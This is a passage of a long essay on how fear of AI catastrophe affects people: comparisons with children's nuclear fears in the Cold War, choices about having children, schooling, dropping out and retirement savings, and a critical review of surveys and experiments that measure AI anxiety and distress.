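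The most worried Californians had better self-esteem than the others, had talked more with their parents and were more hopeful that people could prevent a war. Similarly, the most fearful pupils in a Toronto study felt better able to influence politics, while those who reported no fear felt the most helpless. Talking to parents may give children hope, but confident children may also be readier to talk, and close families may produce both the talk and the confidence. Soviet children reported more family discussion than American ones, and three times as many thought nuclear war preventable. But the researchers met the Soviet children at two summer camps, and nearly all of them had taken part in official peace education.

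None of the studies Beardslee reviewed showed that the nuclear threat had made children mentally ill, and no large study had investigated this. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children at length, thought that most of the deeply worried ones had upper-class parents in the anti-nuclear movement, and that some were faking their worry. Beardslee replied that the large surveys found few differences between classes. A 1994 review, *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, still found little research on young children and only a few studies of families.

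The researchers also had political motives. The Harvard Crimson (1984) complained that they hoped evidence of psychological damage would rouse people against nuclear weapons. *Honey, You're Scaring the Kids*, an essay on the history of childhood fears, argues that adults' dismay at children's distress became mixed up with their own guilt. AI campaigners have similar reasons to talk about frightened children, since Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about children were among the most persuasive. The children of the 1980s may still have been afraid, but the researchers' motives are a reason to prefer surveys whose purpose was hidden from respondents.

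### What to tell children about AI

*Children and the threat of nuclear war* (Escalona, 1962) was a 27-page guide for American parents that sold for 40 cents. *Time*'s report on it quoted a child as saying, "Gary's daddy says Krewship is going to blow all our houses up." Escalona advised parents to use different methods for children of different ages. She also thought that nuclear war was especially hard to discuss because parents knew so little about it, and the same is true of superintelligence.

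In her later paper, Escalona worried about the example adults were setting. Most children saw evasion or lethargy in them, and some saw open despair. They rarely saw an adult face the problem and act without being sure of success. Beardslee likewise advised adults to work through their own feelings before talking to children, then to give them full information and time for questions. He wanted young people to learn that they weren't powerless. He counted learning about the subject and talking it over as action, so they didn't have to become activists.

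Parents who worry about AI have written much more about their own fear than about what they say to their children. Wise says she tells hers "Not a lot". One of her daughters became interested in extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to check the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI, but the children can't really imagine anything worse than the COVID-19 pandemic. Wise thinks climate change and pandas losing their habitat upset them more, because they have heard more about those topics from outside the family.

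One reader replied that parents should generally behave as if they already lived in a utopia, but could still mention the dangers of AI because children love scary stories. This might work with a six-year-old who thinks of AI as a storybook monster, but it could go badly if the child later finds out that their parents believed the dangers were real.

Newser's *AI Pioneer Has Advice for Young Grandson* (2025) reports that a podcast host asked Bengio what he would tell his grandson, who was four by then, about the future of work. Bengio's advice, which did not mention catastrophe, was to "work on the beautiful human being that you can become".

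A child who asks directly whether AI will kill everyone needs a different kind of answer. The Los Angeles Times article *How do we help children cope with fear of nuclear war?* (2017) suggested telling children truthfully that nuclear war is unlikely, that most people don't want it, that people in many governments are working to prevent it, and that they can always bring their worries to their parents. A mother who puts the risk from AI at 1% can say nearly all of this about AI, but one who puts it at 50% can't honestly call catastrophe unlikely. She could still say that experts disagree, that many people are trying to make AI safe, and that her child doesn't have to worry about it alone.

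Whether to raise the subject unasked depends partly on what the child already knows. Wise's silence may spare her younger children a new fear. Silence would do less for a teenager who follows the news and already knows about the danger, like the 15-year-old who commented on LessWrong. It may leave such a teenager thinking, as many Swedish teenagers did, that adults aren't concerned.

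## Decisions under short timelines: having children, schooling and savings

Some people dread what AI may do to a child they don't have yet. *Is the AI timeline too short to have children* is a question posted on LessWrong by someone who had always wanted a family. For years they had planned for a long future in case the forecasts of doom were wrong, but the thought of starting a family became distressing as the time to do it came closer. They wondered whether it would be their fault if AI killed a child they had brought into the world knowing the danger, and how they could look at that child without already mourning.

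Dread like this is relevant to the decision to have a child, because the parent will have to live with it. But it is weak evidence about whether the child would be glad to be alive or how long the family is likely to have.

### Would it be fair to the child?

The writer suspected that a child's happiness depends on hope for the future, so the joy of a short childhood would be false. The parent of a toddler replied that, as a happy child, they had thought about books and games, never about the future. Another person who replied was expecting a baby that year and had worked for about four years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. This person was among the gloomiest forecasters, but was almost offended on children's behalf by the idea that their happiness is worth less than an adult's.

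These replies support Wise's view that a short, happy life is worth having. In another LessWrong discussion, an antinatalist (someone who thinks it wrong to create any human life) objected that parents who lose a ten-year-old to cancer never set out to have a child who would die at ten. The antinatalist added that a child might feel tricked if they learned their parents had never expected them to drive a car or have a first kiss. One reader answered that they would still have wanted to exist even if their parents had known they would die at ten.

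The best-known defence of antinatalism is the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). Benatar argues that everyone who exists suffers, and that people who never exist lose nothing by missing life's pleasures. If he is right, having children has always been wrong, so AI adds little to the case against it.

Several people pointed out that about half of all children used to die before they were 15, and that people had children anyway. One reader thought the cases differed because smallpox might kill one child and spare the next, while an AI catastrophe would kill them all. A couple with four children who each had an independent 50% chance of dying would lose all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), compared with 50% if one event decided whether they all lived or died. That is much worse for the parents. But each child's chance of growing up is the same in both cases, so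 the difference doesn't make having a child any less fair to the child.

### What a short future would cost the parents

In reply to *Would you have a baby in 2024*, another LessWrong question, one commenter called having children "basically a freeroll", a bet that can win but can't lose. The commenter reasoned that having children is wonderful if AI leads to a utopia and makes no difference if AI kills everyone quickly. Someone else objected that parents who expect their child to die live with far more anguish in the years before. The freeroll argument also leaves out the futures in between, where a family survives but the parents can't find work.

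Caring for a baby takes a lot of time and money and leaves parents short of sleep for the first years, and many find that the rewards grow later. Someone who expects disaster in two years might reasonably not want to spend them pregnant or with an infant. The MIRI worker accepted this argument, which only works for very short timelines. One mother had believed something similar before her first child was born. A month after the birth, she suddenly felt that having the child would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day, and she was expecting her second when she wrote. Her experience shows that people can misjudge how soon the rewards will come, though other parents find the first months miserable.

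People who work on AI safety have another reason to hesitate about having children, because a child takes time from work they consider urgent. One parent stopped at one child after raising their estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 30% to over 70%. They thought a second child would substantially hinder their efforts to reduce the risk from AI.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, thinks this reasoning applies to very few people, because people can only do so much creative work in a day and children give them hope and something to protect. Wise is more sceptical that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, productive. She accepts that some people will care more about the work and others about having a family, but thinks it would harm the field if giving up children became a way to show dedication. She suggests spending a lot on childcare as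 a compromise.

The risk of waiting to see how AI turns out before having children, as some people suggest, depends on age and sex. A man of 25 risks very little by waiting five years, but a woman of 39 may lose her chance to have a biological child. Freezing her eggs improves her odds but doesn't guarantee that she will have one.

### Unable or unwilling?

The LessWrong writer who looked at his winter boots and mourned an ordinary life also said that he probably wouldn't get to raise a family. A reader told him that he should say he didn't *want* to. The reader thought the writer had a better than 90% chance of raising children to adulthood if he tried, and pointed out that the writer's own parents had raised him for a world very unlike the one they grew up in.

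The writer answered that raising a family means getting a child from birth to 18, and that he expected AI to kill everyone before then. The two disagreed mostly about AI. The reader put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at about 1%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone within a century at 5%, or 0.05% overall. The writer put the chance of doom at about two-thirds, most of it within 20 years. The reader admitted not having realised the writer's estimate was so high, but said that even on those figures the writer had a 15% chance of success and could still try if he really wanted children.

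Another reader thought "can't" was a fair word for odds like that. The reader argued that most people would accept a couple saying they can't have children if they carried a genetic condition that would probably kill any child of theirs by age three.

The original criticism is more useful to people with less extreme beliefs. A woman who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe in the next 18 years has, by her own estimate, an 80% chance of watching a child grow up. If she tells herself that AI has taken motherhood from her, she may grieve as if the choice were gone, even though she could still change her decision.

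### The comparison with climate change

The toddler's parent thought the question about AI timelines closely resembled some people's reluctance to have children because of climate change. The parent saw both as emotional responses to a frightening world, and warned that people in online communities can frighten one another without learning anything new.

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. 39% said that climate change made them hesitant to have children, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", so at least 17% thought humanity was doomed but didn't report this hesitancy.

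The survey can't show how many of them will stay childless, because they were hesitating rather than decided, and most of the respondents were years away from the decision. Some would have had doubts anyway because of money, housing or the lack of a partner. Even firm plans often change. In an American study that followed people from youth into middle age, fewer than half of the women ended up with the number of children they had intended at 24.

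The same caution applies to what people say about AI. One reader of *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* said they would not have children because they didn't want the children to die early, and that the decision had nothing to do with their career. This is good evidence of the reader's motive, but they may feel differently in five years, especially if the world still looks normal.

### What Julia Wise changes and what she keeps

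*Raising children on the eve of AI* is about parents deciding how to bring up the children they already have. Wise lists several possible futures besides a fairly normal one. AI might kill or incapacitate many people, or there might be more war, pandemics and general chaos. There might be a utopia of plenty in which people live as software, or something she hasn't thought of.

The families around her still expect a child to do well at school, go to a good college, find a career and have a nice life. She thinks this path will probably change a lot during her children's lifetimes, so she compares them to apprentice blacksmiths in 1750. But she points out that 1750 would have been too early to stop teaching the trade. A boy who learned it then could have worked at a forge all his life, because factories and steam engines took a long time to replace older work. The British census still counted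 more than 100,000 blacksmiths in 1851.

If AI changes work at that speed, an ordinary education will serve today's children well. People with short timelines expect the change to come many times faster. Wise doesn't claim to know how fast it will come. She remembers that many religious groups have wrongly expected the end of the world, and she doesn't want to be a "crackpot" who fails to prepare her children for a fairly normal life.

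Her children therefore still go to school. After the COVID-19 pandemic, she doubts they would be happier at home, even if school turned out to be useless for their careers. She has made smaller changes, trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant", after the fable in which the ant stores food for winter while the grasshopper sings. The family travels more, even when the children miss school, and she makes more time for hugs and fun.

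Wise thinks that in many futures, either nothing she teaches her children will matter much or the useful skills will be too strange to predict. So she prepares them for the futures in which skills still matter and parents can guess which ones. She suspects that childcare may become one of the most distinctively human jobs. A friend advised against letting children build their self-image around a career, since careers as we know them may disappear.

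Her readers disagreed about which skills children should learn. One parent planned to teach building and repair, and to leave the children money in case people could no longer get ahead through hard work. Another asked why anyone should trust that manual work will outlast office work, when people 30 years ago would probably have predicted the opposite. A parent of four sons had spent long hours at a computer from about 1988, while their own parents wondered what use it could be. Nobody could have recommended their present job then because it didn't exist.

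Some of Wise's friends encourage their children to play with chatbots so that they grow up used to AI. Wise decided against this in 2024 because she worried more that a child might fall in love with a chatbot or get into some other strange state of mind. A reader's eight-year-old loved using ChatGPT as a maths tutor.

Most of the changes Wise has made have little downside if she is wrong about AI. For example, a child who misses a week of school to see the sea can still become an accountant.

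### Leaving university

A student who leaves university takes a bigger risk. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, Landymore relays an August 2025 Forbes report about Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. Blair told Forbes she worried she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and has no plans to return to university.

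Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had belonged to the university's AI safety club, gave Forbes a different reason for leaving college. If AI is going to automate your career by 2030, he said, each year at college shortens that career by a year. He thought AGI was perhaps four years away. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely, because systems still made things up and made reasoning errors. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, but Marcus's five years don't end until 2030.

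Blair's fear depends on very short timelines, since a student who started in 2023 would normally graduate in 2027. Jurković's argument requires only that careers end soon after graduation. If a student leaves in 2025 instead of graduating in 2027, and AI takes over the work in 2031, she gets six years of work instead of four, a gain of 50%. If she can work until 2067, she gets 42 years instead of 40, a gain of 5%, and she may spend all of them without the degree.

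A student's plans after leaving also matter. Blair took a job in the field she cares about, and many American universities let students return after a leave of absence. Someone who drops out because studying feels pointless, with no plan and no way to return, gives up much more.

People may also leave more because of their surroundings than because of their timelines. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024) describes a London PhD student in machine learning who thought AI was going to kill him. Nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, and he felt lonely and "a bit crazy". A year later he had quit and felt much better, although he still thought AI would probably kill him.

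### Is it still worth saving?

The title of Tobes's post comes from a party in 2022, where a cheerful AI alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, since they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to save less too.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

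Some people also declined to save for retirement during the Cold War. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked in his late twenties at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that studied nuclear strategy. Ellsberg says that he and one colleague, the two youngest people in their department, turned down a very generous retirement plan because they didn't expect to live to collect it. He died in 2023, aged 92, so the pension would have been useful, though his long life doesn't prove that his fear was foolish. Mowshowitz tells a broader version of the story, in which RAND's employees in general famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts.

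The expected value of retirement savings depends on how likely AI is to make them useless before retirement, either by killing their owner or by making money pointless. If savings would otherwise double in value, a 30% chance of this makes them worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times the original amount on average. A 60% chance makes them worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times the original amount, and the break-even point is 50%.

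In June 2023 Tobes asked guests at an event on AI governance to put notes on a chart showing when they expected AGI and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The largest group expected AGI in about 20 years and put the chance of catastrophe at about 25%. The second largest expected it in about seven years and put the chance at about 75%. If the savings become useless only in a catastrophe, their expected value is 1.5 times the original amount for the first group and half the original amount for the second.

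But the calculation treats every pound as equally valuable, and money matters far more to a pensioner who has none. Economists often assume that each doubling of spending adds the same amount to a person's well-being. On that assumption, someone dividing a fixed sum between the present and old age, with no other income later, should save half of it if there is no risk from AI. If there is a 30% chance that the savings become useless, they should save 41%. The pessimist, who puts that chance at 60%, should still save 29%, even though those savings lose value on average.

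The example also assumes that savings will be either normally useful or useless. They could become more valuable than usual if AI takes people's jobs and wages disappear. A reply to *How much money should we be saving for retirement* on the Effective Altruism Forum makes this point, though its writer thinks being able to change jobs quickly would help even more. When Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong users *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* in November 2026, one of the two people who replied was being more careful with money because of AI. Some people hope instead that machines will make everything so cheap that people need little money. Varghese (2026), in *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, accepts that cheaper services could help but thinks changes in a person's pay and biggest bills matter more.

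Pension rules also change the answer. If an employer matches a worker's £1 contribution and the investment then doubles by retirement, the worker has £4. Even with a 60% chance of losing everything, that is worth £1.60 on average. Americans can usually empty a retirement account early if they pay income tax and a 10% penalty, and Mowshowitz argues that after enough years the tax advantages outweigh the penalty. A reply to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* recommends a Roth account, a type of American retirement account, even to people who are certain the world will end by 2030. Savers can withdraw their contributions at any time without tax or penalty, but may owe tax or a penalty on the growth. British savers usually can't touch a private pension until they are at least 55, so the researcher at the party had a better reason than Soares to hold back.

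Feelings about AI also change faster than pensions grow. In February 2024, someone replying to *No one in my org puts money in their pension* wrote that the past week's AI news, mainly the release of Google's Gemini 1.5, had made them regret every pension contribution they had ever made. Nearly three years later, Gemini 1.5 has long been out of date, and people still rely on pensions in retirement.

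### Choices that make sense either way

Several writers offer much the same rule for these decisions. One suggested on LessWrong reducing the regrets you would have if the world ended soon, but never so far that you would be sorry to hear that it wasn't ending. By this rule, you could take your children on a trip you have talked about for years, but not spend so much that news of a treaty to stop dangerous AI would frighten you. Similarly, parents might stop pushing a teenager towards a horrible job, but shouldn't relax so far that the teenager can't cope if life goes on.

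Mowshowitz applies the same thinking to debt. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 has to decide what to do if the world is still there when it comes due. If they mean to repay it, they must start preparing now, so they have gained very little by borrowing. He makes an exception for mortgages. He also thinks living only for fun works for a week or a month and then starts to feel empty.

Decision theorists have a stricter version called minimax regret, which is to choose the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. In this example, a couple are deciding what to do with their savings, and the scores from 0 to 10 are invented.

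| Choice | Regret if the world ends within ten years | Regret if life goes on |
|---|---|---|
| Spend everything now | 0 | 10 |
| Save as usual and skip the trip | 6 | 0 |
| Take the trip and save the rest | 2 | 2 |

Under this rule, the couple should take the trip and save some money, because their regret then can't exceed 2. But the rule doesn't account for how likely each future is. If they minimised average regret instead, they should save as usual if they put the chance of the world ending below 33%, and spend everything if they put it above 80%. The compromise is best between those figures, and for people who don't trust their own estimates.

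There are good reasons for that distrust. Mowshowitz recalls that, by one account, dozens of people once made drastic decisions because of beliefs about AI that made little sense. He thinks they had mostly picked up the beliefs from one another. *Maybe AI risk shouldn't affect your life plan all that much* compares AI forecasts to charity, where many projects that seemed certain to work turned out to have failed badly when someone checked the results.

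One LessWrong reader couldn't imagine being sorry to hear that the world wasn't ending, however much they had spent. They suggested separating foolish decisions from those that were reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary. Another reader preferred the advice to "play to your outs", a card player's phrase for betting on the cards that could still save you. Wise does something similar by teaching her children for the futures in which teaching will matter.

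The no-regret rule works best for choices that people can make in part, such as how much to save or how often to travel, and having a child is not one of them. One reply to the LessWrong writer who was afraid to start a family warned that a couple who decide against children may bitterly regret it in 2050 if the world is still normal. But parents may spend years afraid for their child, and people who fear a future of mass suffering may find that risk impossible to accept. Couples still have to consider how likely they think each future is and how much they want a child.

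## How common and how severe the distress is

No one has counted the people who lose sleep, miss work or stop enjoying life because they expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Researchers have instead measured all kinds of anxiety about AI, public opinion about its risks, and how people respond just after reading a warning. They have also surveyed a small group of people who work on such dangers for a living. Some of the percentages are high, but they depend heavily on what the researchers asked.

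### What "AI anxiety" covers

The best-known questionnaire is the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which Wang and Wang developed in English. Its 21 statements cover four dimensions of AI anxiety. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so total scores run from 21 to 147.

| Dimension | Number of statements | What they are about |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 8 | Being afraid to learn how AI products work, or of falling behind |
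| Job replacement | 6 | AI taking jobs and making people lazy or dependent |
| Sociotechnical blindness | 4 | Misuse, malfunction, robots acting on their own and other problems |
| AI configuration | 3 | Finding humanlike robots creepy or frightening |

The third name comes from the idea that people fear AI partly because they overlook how much it depends on humans. None of the 21 statements mentions extinction. The closest is about being afraid that an AI product could get out of control and malfunction, which could also describe a fault in an ordinary machine.

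Suppose a man's only fear is that AI will escape human control and kill everyone. He strongly agrees with the four statements on sociotechnical blindness and strongly disagrees with the other 17, so he scores 4 × 7 + 17 × 1 = 45. A woman who is terrified only of learning new software scores 8 × 7 + 13 × 1 = 69, which makes her much more anxious about AI than he is on this scale.

Her score would be almost exactly average in Germany. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 3,270 adults there in January 2025 and found a mean of 69.6 (*Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*). That is about 3.3 per statement, slightly below the neutral answer of 4, toward disagreement. Women, older people and people with less education scored higher. The sample matched the German population by age, sex and region, but only about 11% of those invited completed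 the survey.

People with higher AI anxiety scores also had more symptoms of general anxiety (a correlation of 0.34) and depression (0.32). AI anxiety therefore accounts statistically for about 12% of the variation in general anxiety and 10% of the variation in depression. AI may be making some people ill, but people who worry about everything will also worry about AI. Surveying people only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

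The psychiatrist So Hye Jo takes a broader view of the subject. Jo (2026), in *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, reviews the research and sorts the anxiety into five categories:

- fear of being unable to learn and adapt fast enough
- fear of losing one's job, and with it one's role in life
- distrust of AI systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain
- unease about machines that seem human
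- fear of a catastrophic future, including a threat to human survival

Only the last is about catastrophe. The third covers matters such as privacy and biased decisions, although its full name includes "loss of control". It would include someone whose bank uses AI to refuse her a loan without giving reasons.

Jo also describes an earlier theory that people can come to fear AI by having a bad experience with it, seeing it harm someone else, hearing about its dangers, or finding it too unfamiliar to predict. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people who fear one must have acquired the fear mainly through warnings and imagination. A worker who has lost a job to AI is anxious because of something that happened to her, even if her anxiety score is the same as theirs.

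Jo regards AI anxiety as a source of stress that can worsen existing problems, and finds little evidence so far that it causes any particular mental disorder. In one study in the review, stress from AI technology accounted for about 12% of the differences in anxiety among 217 Romanian adults, much like the German result. Participants in this study were also surveyed only once, and the questions were about technostress, so it provides little evidence about people who fear extinction.

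### The study in which 96% feared death

In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) questioned 300 people in Saudi Arabia between July and December 2023. They reported that 96% feared death in the context of rapid AI progress, 93% were anxious about condemnation and 92.7% were anxious about meaninglessness.

The team used an existing questionnaire of 13 yes-or-no statements about the fears that, according to the theologian Paul Tillich, come with being human. They put the phrase "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" before each statement but left the statements themselves, which were about life in general, unchanged. 271 people (90%) said yes to "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," and 185 people (62%) said no to a statement that they weren't anxious about death because they were prepared for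 whatever it brings.

Neither statement is about whether AI might kill anyone. A man who has feared death since his father's heart attack could truthfully agree with the first while ignoring the phrase before it.

The answers of people who knew nothing about recent AI suggest that many did just that. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they were not aware of developments such as ChatGPT. Only 12 people in the whole study did not count as fearing death, so at least 131 of those 143 must have counted as fearing it, and recent AI can hardly have been the cause.

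The headline figure of 96% also depends on a generous way of counting. It represents 288 people, but only 271 gave the anxious answer to one statement about death and 185 to the other, so one anxious answer must have been enough to be counted. If so, 168 people (271 + 185 − 288), or 56%, gave the anxious answer to both.

Some of the other results are hard to believe. About 82% said no to the statement "I know life has meaning", perhaps because the reworded statements confused them. The paper also lists 211 participants as single in one table and 211 as married in another, so its comparisons between single and married people are unreliable.

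Alkhalifah and colleagues recruited people through social media using an English-language form, and half of the respondents were in their twenties. The main problem, though, is that everyone saw the phrase about AI, and a better sample would not have fixed this. Leaving the phrase out for a random half of the participants would have shown how much it affected the answers. If 95% of that half had also counted as fearing death, for example, the mention of AI would have added only one percentage point.

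### What the public says it worries about

Large surveys consistently find that people are uneasy about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked 5,023 American adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The question was about AI in general, so the answers don't show how many people had extinction in mind.

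The same month, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and poorer people were more concerned than average about its negative effects. But people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The foundation wants the public to demand action on AI, so it had no obvious reason to play down the concern.

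The share of people who report a fear depends heavily on how the question is worded, as it did in the surveys of children's fear of nuclear war. When asked directly in various polls, about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) analysed the fears that 330 Americans described in their own words. They mentioned a decline in jobs 144 times, irresponsible use of AI 66 times and misinformation 55 times. They mentioned AI becoming uncontrollable 49 times, or about once for every seven participants. Human extinction was not a separate theme, although some of those 49 mentions may have included it.

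Even when a survey asks about extinction itself, people who give the same answer can feel very differently. The polling firm YouGov wrote a question asking how concerned people are that AI could end the human race, with answers from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned". *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) repeated it in a survey of Americans. A father who has slept three hours a night since he read *AI 2027* would tick "very concerned", but so might a retired teacher who thinks the government should act and goes about her day as usual.

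A survey could distinguish people in distress from people who are only worried by asking how often they think about the danger, whether they can stop, and whether the worry has affected their sleep, work or relationships. The Rethink Priorities question about worry in daily life covered part of this, and most American adults said they worried little or not at all. The rest are not all in distress, because someone can worry about AI every morning and still have a good day.

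*Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a smaller survey of 402 people that the psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano ran in June 2023. Most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were lonelier or higher in neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions) took a less favourable view of AI's effects on society. These answers are more than three years old, and AI has become far more capable since. Half of the participants had also talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes just before the survey, which may have influenced how they felt about AI.

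In September 2026, KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reported that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI. The figure comes from Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy and benefits when people think anxiety is common. The television station's article is a copy of a page on the company's website about help for AI anxiety. The figure may still be right, and it is lower than many estimates of public concern, but "anxious about AI" can mean anything from worry about exam cheating to fear of extinction.

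### What therapists see

Therapists can describe how the worry affects a particular person, which polls miss. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026), published in The Week in October, collected several accounts. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, had told The New York Times that discussing fears about AI was now a regular part of her working day. She said that she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career and that even clients outside the technology industry were affected. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, uses the term "techistential dread" for the vertigo of wondering whether a new technology will help people or harm them.

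These accounts show that some people worry enough about AI to raise it in therapy, but not how many. Silicon Valley has more people who build AI, or fear losing their jobs to it, than almost anywhere else. Clients may also mention AI more often because it is in the news every day, as they mentioned COVID-19 in 2020. Wilkes's dread includes uncertainty about whether new technology will bring people more or fewer opportunities, so a client who has it may never have thought about extinction.

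Coleman says the number of people bringing these worries to therapy will probably rise exponentially, but none of the therapists gives a current count, which that prediction would need as a starting point.

A couple of other therapists, who mostly treat people working on existential risks, described their clients' reactions in more detail to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that tackle major global problems. Some clients felt a kind of high when they first learned about the danger, because they had discovered something important that few people took seriously and had a chance to help. Later they slipped into what Rodriguez calls a chronic, low-grade emergency. They became constantly alert to danger, checked the news compulsively and felt unable to slow down.

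Rodriguez felt the early excitement herself and finds it a little awkward to admit. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, thinks it is common. He says people are drawn to special knowledge about the fate of the world, which can also give them a purpose and a community. A survey about fear alone would miss this excitement, and a survey of people only in their first enthusiastic months would miss any distress that came later.

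### Experiments with warnings of extinction

A survey can't show whether arguments about AI cause distress, because people who are already anxious may seek out those arguments. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to read a warning and comparing them with the rest. Several have done this, but most measured opinions rather than distress.

The largest set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), had 10,800 participants in the US and the UK. Some read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The warnings of extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first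 study and 0.25 in the third. People still considered the immediate harms more likely.

Someone whose answer rises by a quarter of a point on such a scale may feel nothing. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about feelings towards AI in the second of the three studies, but they don't report the result in their paper.

A master's dissertation comes closer to measuring distress. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna describes a University of Oxford experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups read an article about AI risk that was frightening, hopeful or moved from fear to hope, and a fourth group served as a control. The readers then reported the emotions they had felt while reading. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% gave extinction risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group. Statistical analysis suggested that fear was the main reason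 for the higher ratings.

A short article can frighten people, and the fear can change what they think of the risk. Nobody checked whether they were still afraid the next day. The study also used only one article of each kind, so the frightening one may have had its effect partly because of some other feature, such as a memorable example. Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

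In a smaller experiment, *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, 170 Americans read either about websites where AI agents talk to one another without people or about ordinary uses of AI that serve people. The first group saw AI as more of an existential threat, and the results for general anxiety about AI were similar. The effect came mostly from heavy users of AI. This is surprising if fear comes from unfamiliarity, as future shock would suggest, but the idea of AI agents talking among themselves may have been new even to heavy users. With so few participants, the difference between heavy and light users needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

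Other studies assessed people before and after a warning but had no comparison group. In a pilot study that Wilson reported on the Effective Altruism Forum, 52% of readers became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. Some may have reported more concern because they could tell the researcher hoped for that answer.

In March 2026, Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, at an event that also included a two-sided conversation and audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 attendees gave before and after it. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power was 70%. Among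 people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and none raised it.

These people had chosen to attend, and the speaker was one of the paper's two authors. But the paper's greatest limitation for judging distress is that the survey had questions about probability, confidence and priorities, and none about emotion. A newcomer who left believing in a 70% risk could have been devastated or untroubled. Carlsmith's fear came ten years after he met the argument, which suggests that such a person might not know their own reaction for a long time.

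A useful experiment would measure people's sleep, anxiety and daily functioning before they heard a warning about transformative AI, then again a day, a month and a year later. Researchers would also have to help anyone who became seriously distressed, which may be one reason such studies are rare.

### People who work on the danger

The most detailed figures on distress come from Greenberg's team, which in 2026 surveyed people who had chosen to work in what effective altruists call high-impact causes. Greenberg discussed the results with Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

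The team gave them a list of psychological difficulties and asked which ones they experienced because of their work. The median respondent chose six.

| Difficulty | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Trouble switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome, the secret fear of not being good enough | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
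| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Difficulties with other people | 28% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few seemed to have generalised anxiety disorder or major depressive disorder, which surprised Rodriguez given how many had thought of leaving. Greenberg's explanation is that these diagnoses describe particular patterns of symptoms, and people can struggle a great deal without having them.

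The explanation is reasonable. Someone who ticks "hopelessness or depression" may mean they feel low on Sunday evenings, while a diagnosis of major depression requires several symptoms on most days for at least two weeks. Answering emails at midnight and feeling guilty on holiday are not a disorder, but they may still wear a person out.

The survey included people who worked on animal welfare and on building the effective altruism community, although people often cite it as a study of AI safety workers. An activist who couldn't stop thinking about factory farms would have counted towards the 68% who couldn't switch off. The published percentages don't separate these groups, so the figures for AI safety workers alone could be higher or lower.

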